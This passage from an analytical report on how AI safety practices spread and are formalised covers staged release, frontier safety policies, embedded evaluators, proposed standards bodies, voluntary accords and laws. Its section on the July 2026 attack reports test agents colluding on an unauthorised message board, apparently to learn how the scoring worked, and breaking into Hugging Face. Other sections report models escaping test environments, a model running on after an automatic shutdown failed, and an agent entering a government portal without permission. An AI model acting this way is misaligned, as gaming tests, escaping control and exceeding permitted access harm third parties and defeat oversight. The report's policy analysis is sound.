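Few of these routes require a concentrated industry. Thousands of businesses owned boilers when inspection became compulsory, and one tug company's radios were enough to influence a court. Consolidation mostly helps by making it easier for firms to agree on common equipment and pay for rule-writing bodies. It is essential only where a single firm must be large enough to bear the cost for everyone, which even the Pennsylvania Railroad found too difficult.

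| Condition | Example | Role of consolidation | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer inspects firms and can refuse cover | Hartford and steam boilers | Independent | Cheaper insurers that don't inspect |
| A law binds every firm, and someone enforces it | State boiler rules | Independent | Repeal, or too few inspectors |
| A regulator adopts an industry body's rules | Bureau of Explosives | Helped, because large members can pay for the body | The regulator develops its own expertise |
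| Courts expect the practice of a careful firm | The T.J. Hooper | Independent | A better or cheaper precaution |
| Regulations cite a private standard | OSHA and API standards | Helped, because large firms can staff committees | An amendment to the regulation |
| A major buyer requires the practice and checks it | AstraZeneca and DNA screening | Helped by consolidation among buyers | The buyer stops checking |
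| Professionals train in the practice | Boiler inspectors | Independent | A technology that needs different skills |
| Firms' equipment has to work together | Railway air brakes | Helped, because fewer firms have to agree | A replacement that works with the old equipment |
| One firm gains enough to pay for everyone | The firm with 40 percent of the market in the scandal example | Needs it | The firm loses market share or fears scandal less |

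## Did small AI labs set the norms for large ones?

AI developers began adopting safety practices with little of the outside pressure that sustained boiler inspection. In 2019 no American law required a company to test a language model before releasing it, and no insurer could require an inspection. The practices that spread in those years are therefore a fair test of how far a small developer can lead by example. They include staged release, which OpenAI tried in 2019, and frontier safety policies, the first of which Anthropic published in 2023.

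### What happened to staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI, then an organisation of about 100 people, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It first published a version about a twelfth of the full size, then larger ones in May and August, and finally the complete model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in November. In a staged release like this, the developer widens access in steps and looks for misuse before each one. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

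A few others were cautious too. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first shared the largest version of Grover, which wrote and detected fake news, only with people who applied. But in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full GPT-2, using what they said was about $50,000 of computing. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in full the next month. By November OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, but anyone could get a similar model elsewhere, much as a customer refused by one DNA supplier can order from another.

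When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the parameters on its own servers and offered access, at first only to applicants it had approved. This let it watch for misuse, cut off customers, and charge for access. Other companies that keep their models private now commonly give new models to selected testers before releasing them to the public.

Meta tried to control access to its LLaMA model while still handing out the parameters. In February 2023 it gave them to researchers who applied, and somebody leaked them online within about a week. That July Meta let almost anyone download the next version. A developer can delay releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but can't take it back if the next stage goes badly. The only part of staged release that lasted was the one that suited companies selling access to their models.

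### What a frontier safety policy contains

Several people who had worked at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It had about 160 employees that July, according to the New York Times, while Google's parent company had about 180,000. Despite its small staff, Anthropic had access to substantial funding. Within a week of the policy's publication, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in the company.

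The policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined the safeguards for near-term models in detail but left those for much more capable models largely blank, hoping to fill them in later. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, the policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer).

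METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Some way to oversee whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
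| Protection of the model's parameters against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Most of the policies with thresholds cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many also cover AI that speeds up AI research. The elements that all twelve policies share tend to be those that leave a company the most freedom. A promise to update the policy hardly restricts a company. A promise to halt development could make it lose its place in the market, and a third of the policies don't include that promise.

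### Copying or common causes?

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both tied safeguards to capability thresholds, as Anthropic's policy did. Anthropic says its policy encouraged these frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

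But these companies had other reasons to write similar documents at about the same time. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four others promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The British government, preparing for a summit that November, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including their practices for "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI announced its preparedness team the week before the summit.

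OpenAI and Anthropic also shared an adviser, METR, which had tested early models from both and says it introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, before any company had one. Ideas may also have spread through staff moves, since Anthropic's founders and their former colleagues at OpenAI had spent years discussing the same risks. OpenAI might therefore have written a similar policy even if Anthropic had published nothing, though perhaps later and with a different structure.

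Governments seem to have mattered more for the later adopters. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with policies more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. More than half of these companies therefore adopted their policies around or after the deadline agreed with governments.

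The total was still twelve in March 2026, according to Williams and Freund. SaferAI, another non-profit, found that six of the companies that signed at Seoul or later, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu, had missed the deadline and still had no policy. The agreement contained no penalty for this. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish such frameworks.

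On this evidence, Anthropic and METR probably shaped what the documents look like, while governments persuaded most of the companies to write one. That is an achievement for an organisation of 160 people. The German gene synthesis firms achieved something similar, since they too supplied a draft when others wanted a standard.

### What the policies commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks; measuring risks and deciding which are acceptable; reducing risks; and making someone in the company responsible for them. A policy got 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 percent if it met the highest standard. A promise that a company "will"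 do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored the fourth, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54, three times the median.

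Stelling and colleagues considered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to have the most capable models, but the best policy on 16 of the 65 criteria came from another company. G42 promised yearly outside audits of whether it follows its policy, and was the only company with a formal management committee for AI risk. Amazon scored 74 percent for its description of how it protects models from theft, while Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40 percent. Microsoft did most to name the executives responsible for particular risks, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills.

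These companies may know more about running audits and securing data centres. They may also find it easier to make strict promises because they are less likely to have to keep them. A company whose models are two years behind the leaders' can promise to stop at a dangerous threshold without expecting to reach it soon.

The scores have other weaknesses. SaferAI helped write G42's policy and then ranked it third. Stelling and colleagues judged only what the policies promise, so a careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful one with a vague policy. xAI committed in its policy to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

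It is hard to find a large developer that has adopted one of a smaller developer's better practices. Two of the five leading developers revised their policies while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both policies became vaguer. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils that reviewed its decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function" and dropped a numerical example from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research.

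Meta is a possible exception. It rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But the index covers much more than written policies, and a company can rise in a ranking because others get worse.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause failed the tests for an entrenched norm before the company ever had to act on it. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer implied that Anthropic would stop developing or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable.

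The revision also moved some of the most expensive safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. One was security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model. Anthropic had earlier described the safeguards it would need for two levels beyond its current models, but now it described them only for the next level. It kept the protections it was already using, including those it had introduced in May 2025 against chemical and biological weapons.

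Anthropic gives several reasons for the decision. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments of the danger, but its test results were too ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. American politics had shifted to prioritizing competitiveness, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation.

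If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force an expensive pause, the company also had a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund find this argument persuasive and think it's better to be honest about a promise than to leave one in place that nobody will follow. They also point out that the promise had been conditional since the policy's second version, in October 2024, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

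Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can realistically act alone, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

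The most important change may be that Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. In the threshold model, this change is roughly equivalent to the firm that was willing to go first deciding to wait for another, so the stronger safeguards may never spread.

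Anthropic did add some commitments. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining its reasons for going ahead with a model, and it grades itself against a published list of safety goals. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs about the same. This promise could help good practices spread from smaller companies, but it leaves out the expensive practices that most need support.

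It is unclear whether other labs followed. Williams and Freund feared in March 2026 that competitors would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. But some had already loosened theirs. OpenAI's policy had a clause about competitors' behaviour by 2025, and Google DeepMind added one to the third version of its policy that year. Anthropic's clause was older than either, so the exception may have spread much as the policies did.

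Anthropic's list of policy versions shows three further revisions by the end of May 2026. A company can evidently change such a policy far more easily than OSHA could update its limits on toxic substances. This makes it easier to correct mistakes, but also to remove a rule just before it becomes burdensome to follow.

### How a norm can erode from within

Anthropic announced its change and defended it in public, but a norm can also weaken while its wording stays the same. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. When people repeatedly depart from a safety rule and nothing goes wrong, they come to regard the departure as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are prone to this even when everyone involved is competent and sincere.

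Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The launch had been delayed several times, and managers were under pressure to fly. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although the burden of proof should have been on the managers. The managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

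Barkett and colleagues find the same pressure and false reassurance at AI companies, where people treat a release that causes no disaster as a reason for the next one. They add two other causes. Information about danger may never reach decision-makers, as happened at Three Mile Island, where operators had got used to handling small faults informally. Inspectors can also become too close to the company they inspect. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and managers at the agency had overruled concerns raised by its engineers.

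The argument is plausible, but all three cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations drift in this way and then correct themselves. Barkett and colleagues accept this. Much of what they say about AI companies also rests on analogy and on public statements by departing staff, because outsiders have rarely been able to watch these companies make decisions.

Clauses about competitors could produce a similar drift without anybody breaking a rule. Suppose each of three developers may accept up to 10 percent more risk than its riskiest competitor, and the first starts at a risk level of 100. The second can then go to 110, the third to 121 and the first to 133. The actual clauses are less permissive, and Anthropic's older one required it to argue publicly for regulation if it used the exception. But Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern, that when one company lowers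 its standard, it lowers the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, however, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

Outside reviewers can notice drift that insiders miss. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report that dealt with AI research by AI models (METR 2026). It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR could publish this criticism, but it had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

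### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Both companies were already large, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes them as seeking trillion-dollar valuations.

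The promise proved hard to carry out. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' sources, both companies were still asking on 5 October for strict control over publication, because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

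On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its evaluators. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The details for Apollo come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

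| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, except for customer data, legal advice and model designs | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Only with employees OpenAI has authorised |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but needs OpenAI to confirm what employees say unless it can establish it independently |
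| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable |

OpenAI's terms are clearly narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the pilot as support for a less demanding voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House in September. But OpenAI's other evaluators have different terms, and METR can choose what to investigate in one of its two assessments there. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses safety tests when it decides whether to release a model, the point at which commercial pressure should be strongest.

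Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. Its first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a developer should do this job. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it hasn't worked with before. Six people can read only a fraction of what a large AI company produces. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside big banks, but unlike a bank, it can ask them to leave.

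The practice had some precedent before September. In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). As recently as June, though, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about a new model. Even with their limits, METR's new terms at Anthropic are a large improvement on that.

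METR helped start both frontier safety policies and inside evaluations, although it doesn't develop frontier models. It can spread a practice by working with several competitors at once, which a developer can't easily do. But it depends on those companies for access, and a company that dislikes its findings can decline to invite it back.

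## Who is writing AI's safety rules as the field concentrates?

METR has to negotiate access with each AI company separately. Common rules on testing, auditing and reporting could set the terms of access for every developer at once. Companies and governments proposed several sets of such rules in 2026, and the same few American companies helped write most of the voluntary ones.

### Is frontier AI consolidating?

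Who writes AI's safety rules varies between layers of the industry. Frontier developers train models and sell access to them. These developers need data centres, which need chips, and other companies build applications on the models.

Revenue among AI developers is heavily concentrated. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion by late September. Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the two companies alone would push the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, unless all other developers together earned more than about $90 billion a year.

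The cost of computing keeps most newcomers out of the data-centre layer. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of this pays for training frontier models, and some of these companies rent computing power to developers they compete with. The chip layer depends even more on one firm, Nvidia. It sold $89 billion of data-centre products in three months, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026).

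Two acquisitions in 2026 combined companies from different layers of the AI industry. In September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open-weight models, so a chip maker will own much of the distribution of models that compete with its largest customers' products. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, bought Cursor, whose code editor relies partly on other companies' models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed doing so on 12 November. Neither deal removed a frontier developer from the market, but they showed how much a smaller company can depend on a supplier that is also a rival.

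Technical leadership is much less settled than revenue. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models work out unfamiliar games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overtook it in September. By the end of that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But a change of leader among the same few companies doesn't make the market less concentrated, since three firms with equal market shares score 3,333 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index whichever of them has the best model.

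Open-weight models are better evidence against consolidation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi says its latest open-weight model scores 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. In Klepper's account of the car industry, newcomers eventually couldn't enter at a profit. Xiaomi entered AI late and still came fairly close to the leaders, although a high score doesn't mean the model makes money.

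A few companies already hold most of the money and computing power in frontier AI, but the knowledge needed to build a capable model still spreads quickly. If the three or four largest sellers agreed on a safety practice, it would cover most of what customers pay for, but not the slightly weaker models that anyone can download.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

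Outsiders came to doubt every AI developer, just as they had doubted every firm that used similar technology after Bhopal and Three Mile Island. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had escaped from test environments. On 20 September an automatic shutdown system failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. At the end of the month OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model, which prompted President Trump to call the heads of the leading developers to the White House.

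The industry had a proposal for common rules before the attack became public. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to the Chinese financial news report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026). But the attack gave companies a reason to act on the idea. Amodei cited it in September when he called on developers to slow down and agree on safety standards.

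### A standards body planned by three companies

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up the standards body themselves, without government oversight. They provisionally call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

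The three companies first wanted the government involved. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order to create it. The plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Stan, in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), says it failed because it lacked support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

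SAFA would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before a developer releases a model
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- deciding who is qualified to audit models and the companies that make them

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already does some testing, but 李 reports that some members doubt the center has enough resources. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the federal center. If Barnes got the post, someone from a small non-profit would have a formal role in deciding how the largest developers test their models.

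The three companies modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. FINRA can fine and expel its members, but much of its power comes from the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve FINRA's rules. The law also requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, so a broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. An AI developer that left SAFA would lose nothing comparable, and Stan notes that the plan sets out no enforcement powers.

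Without such powers, SAFA would look more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, than like FINRA. It might still have more influence than Responsible Care did if customers refused to buy, or insurers refused to cover, models that its accredited auditors hadn't approved. Governments could also write its standards into law, as American states did with the boiler code.

SAFA's first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, but its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would write the benchmarks that determine which models are capable enough, and it hasn't decided who can become a member.

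Meta and Nvidia objected to joint standards for different reasons. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta's Zuckerberg thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, and he argues that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. Nvidia's Huang regards safety as an engineering problem that companies should solve, and he thinks regulation could slow innovation.

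The chemical industry's record partly supports Zuckerberg's argument, since firms reduced the accidents that cost them money. But his argument leaves out the harm to other companies. An accident at one chemical company also lowered the value of others, and the company responsible had no reason to count that loss. Similarly, the attack on Hugging Face harmed a company that had no part in OpenAI's test.

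Both objectors also have commercial reasons to oppose the plan. Nvidia sells chips to almost every developer, so a rule that reduced the number of developers could reduce its sales. Meta would have to follow standards that three competitors had written. Their objections could still be right, just as SAFA's founders could be right about safety while benefiting from a barrier to entry.

SAFA was still a plan in early December 2026. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, but none of them seems to have announced that SAFA had begun work. The only reports of a formal launch come from a news aggregator, which is weak evidence because the founders would have good reason to publicise a launch themselves.

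### The White House accord and its deadlines

Meta and Nvidia did sign a different set of commitments on 29 September, joining Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in what the White House calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December the administration and the companies set dates for carrying it out, The Standard reported, citing a White House statement. The table lists the accord's four terms with those dates.

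| Term | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's alignment (whether it does what its developer intends) and keep it out of systems it shouldn't enter | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that monitors model safety | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
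| An independent committee of the board that reviews compliance | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines improve on a statement of principles because they show whether a company has done something, but they don't show how well it was done. A developer could meet all of them with an inexperienced auditor, a small team and a committee that met once. The chemical industry's audits had a similar weakness.

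Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. SAFA is supposed to set qualifications for auditors, but the deadline for hiring one may pass before SAFA exists. Companies could then have long contracts with auditors who don't meet the later standard, which would give them a reason to keep that standard low enough for those auditors to pass.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) noted that day, in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, that its scope and enforcement were unclear. The December milestones don't require the companies to inspect one another, as American nuclear operators do through INPO. Each company checks itself, with help from an auditor it has hired. This probably explains why Zuckerberg could sign the accord while opposing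 joint standards.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Its supporters can reasonably argue that it reached companies SAFA would leave out. But all six signatories were large companies, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. SpaceX attended the December meeting in place of xAI, which it owns.

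### Who signed in Paris and who attended in London

Smaller developers were more visible in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies among its signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) adds a tenth, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch government lists nine states, including Britain and Japan, while Stanciuc lists six and leaves out both.

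Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States or China, although the American Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Nvidia isn't on either list, but Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying, is on both. The Paris call and the White House accord have only two companies in common, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Developers promised in Paris to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know about. They also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, and to work toward independent oversight of their governance. Their promise to support outside evaluation is weaker, since it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for employees to report serious dangers.

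Two passages suit open-weight developers particularly well. The words "within their control" matter because a developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Another clause calls for developers to address the danger of "abliteration", a technique for altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, while preserving the benefits of open-weight models. Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs all have a stake in open-weight models, so it would be natural for them to have asked for such wording, but the declaration doesn't show who did.

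The French group CeSIA criticised the call as too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit adds that nobody has explained how signatories will enforce it. The declaration cites the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 as part of its groundwork, but those are a poor precedent because several companies missed their deadline without penalty.

The Dumfries House Principles are even vaguer. King Charles III brought AI executives together in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then led confidential discussions about a set of principles. The king launched the resulting ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose people contributed.

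No company formally signed the principles, according to *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that draws on reports from the BBC and the news agency PA. The principles require no reporting and have no means of enforcement, and the foundation says they aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system. People close to the king treated the companies' help with drafting and their presence at the reception as signs of support.

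A few of the principles could still matter if somebody turned them into rules. One gives developers and the companies that use their models "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as The National reports. Courts could draw on language like this when they decide what a careful developer should have done, though American courts may give even a detailed consensus standard little weight. Another is that countries should agree on red lines, for example on biological weapons and AI that copies itself without permission. Britain hopes to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to reach a global agreement on AI by November 2027.

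Google and Nvidia helped with the Dumfries House Principles but did not join the Paris call. The Paris call requires more of a company, so their choice may show how little the principles require. But Google may have preferred American standards, since it was helping to plan SAFA at the time. Its absence from the Paris call is weak evidence that it opposes the practices the call lists.

### Which company practices became law

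A company can't leave a law by withdrawing its signature, as it can with any of these agreements. By the end of 2026 the European Union and several American states had laws aimed at frontier developers, and Australia was planning one.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A separate code of practice, published in July 2025, details how to do this. Independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. Mistral, Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

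A developer that rejects the code must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it complies. Rejecting the code therefore gave Meta less freedom than being absent from the Paris call did. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, 3 percent would be almost $2 billion.

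California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the European figure. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

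New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers frontier developers with revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a law for large frontier developers as well. A company that operates nationally will probably find it easier to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to run a separate programme in each state, as boiler makers found when they sold to states with different codes.

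Australia decided to legislate after one of OpenAI's agents entered a government health-statistics portal without permission on 18 June. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. According to Boston 25 News, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman about the delay, and his government then announced a regulator for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. Under the proposals listed in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. The government has not yet published a draft bill, a start date or a threshold for deciding which companies the law would cover.

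Published safety frameworks are the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming a formal rule. Three years after Anthropic published the first one, Californian law and the European code required something similar, and Australia planned to. Reports on new models also began as a voluntary practice, after Google researchers proposed a standard format in 2019. Outside testing, which was voluntary at first too, is now part of the European code and the Australian plan, but California only asks large developers to describe how they use outside testers.

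The duty to report incidents quickly, by contrast, came mainly from governments that already required similar reports in other industries. Developers had no settled practice of telling governments when a model misbehaved, and OpenAI's three-month delay in Australia shows why officials didn't want to rely on one. The duty therefore supports the view that outsiders set the rules, unlike the frameworks, which suggest that early developers do.

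The laws also require less than the original frameworks promised. Anthropic's first policy implied that the company would pause training if its safeguards fell behind. California requires a large developer to have a framework and follow it, but lets the developer decide most of what it says. The developer can later weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

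The European code is stricter on this point. A signatory has to decide in advance which systemic risks it would accept, and it may go ahead with a model only if the risks meet that standard. The company still writes the standard, but it has to explain its reasoning to a regulator, which makes it harder to weaken or abandon its commitments quietly than under a purely voluntary policy.

### Which developers the thresholds miss

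A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

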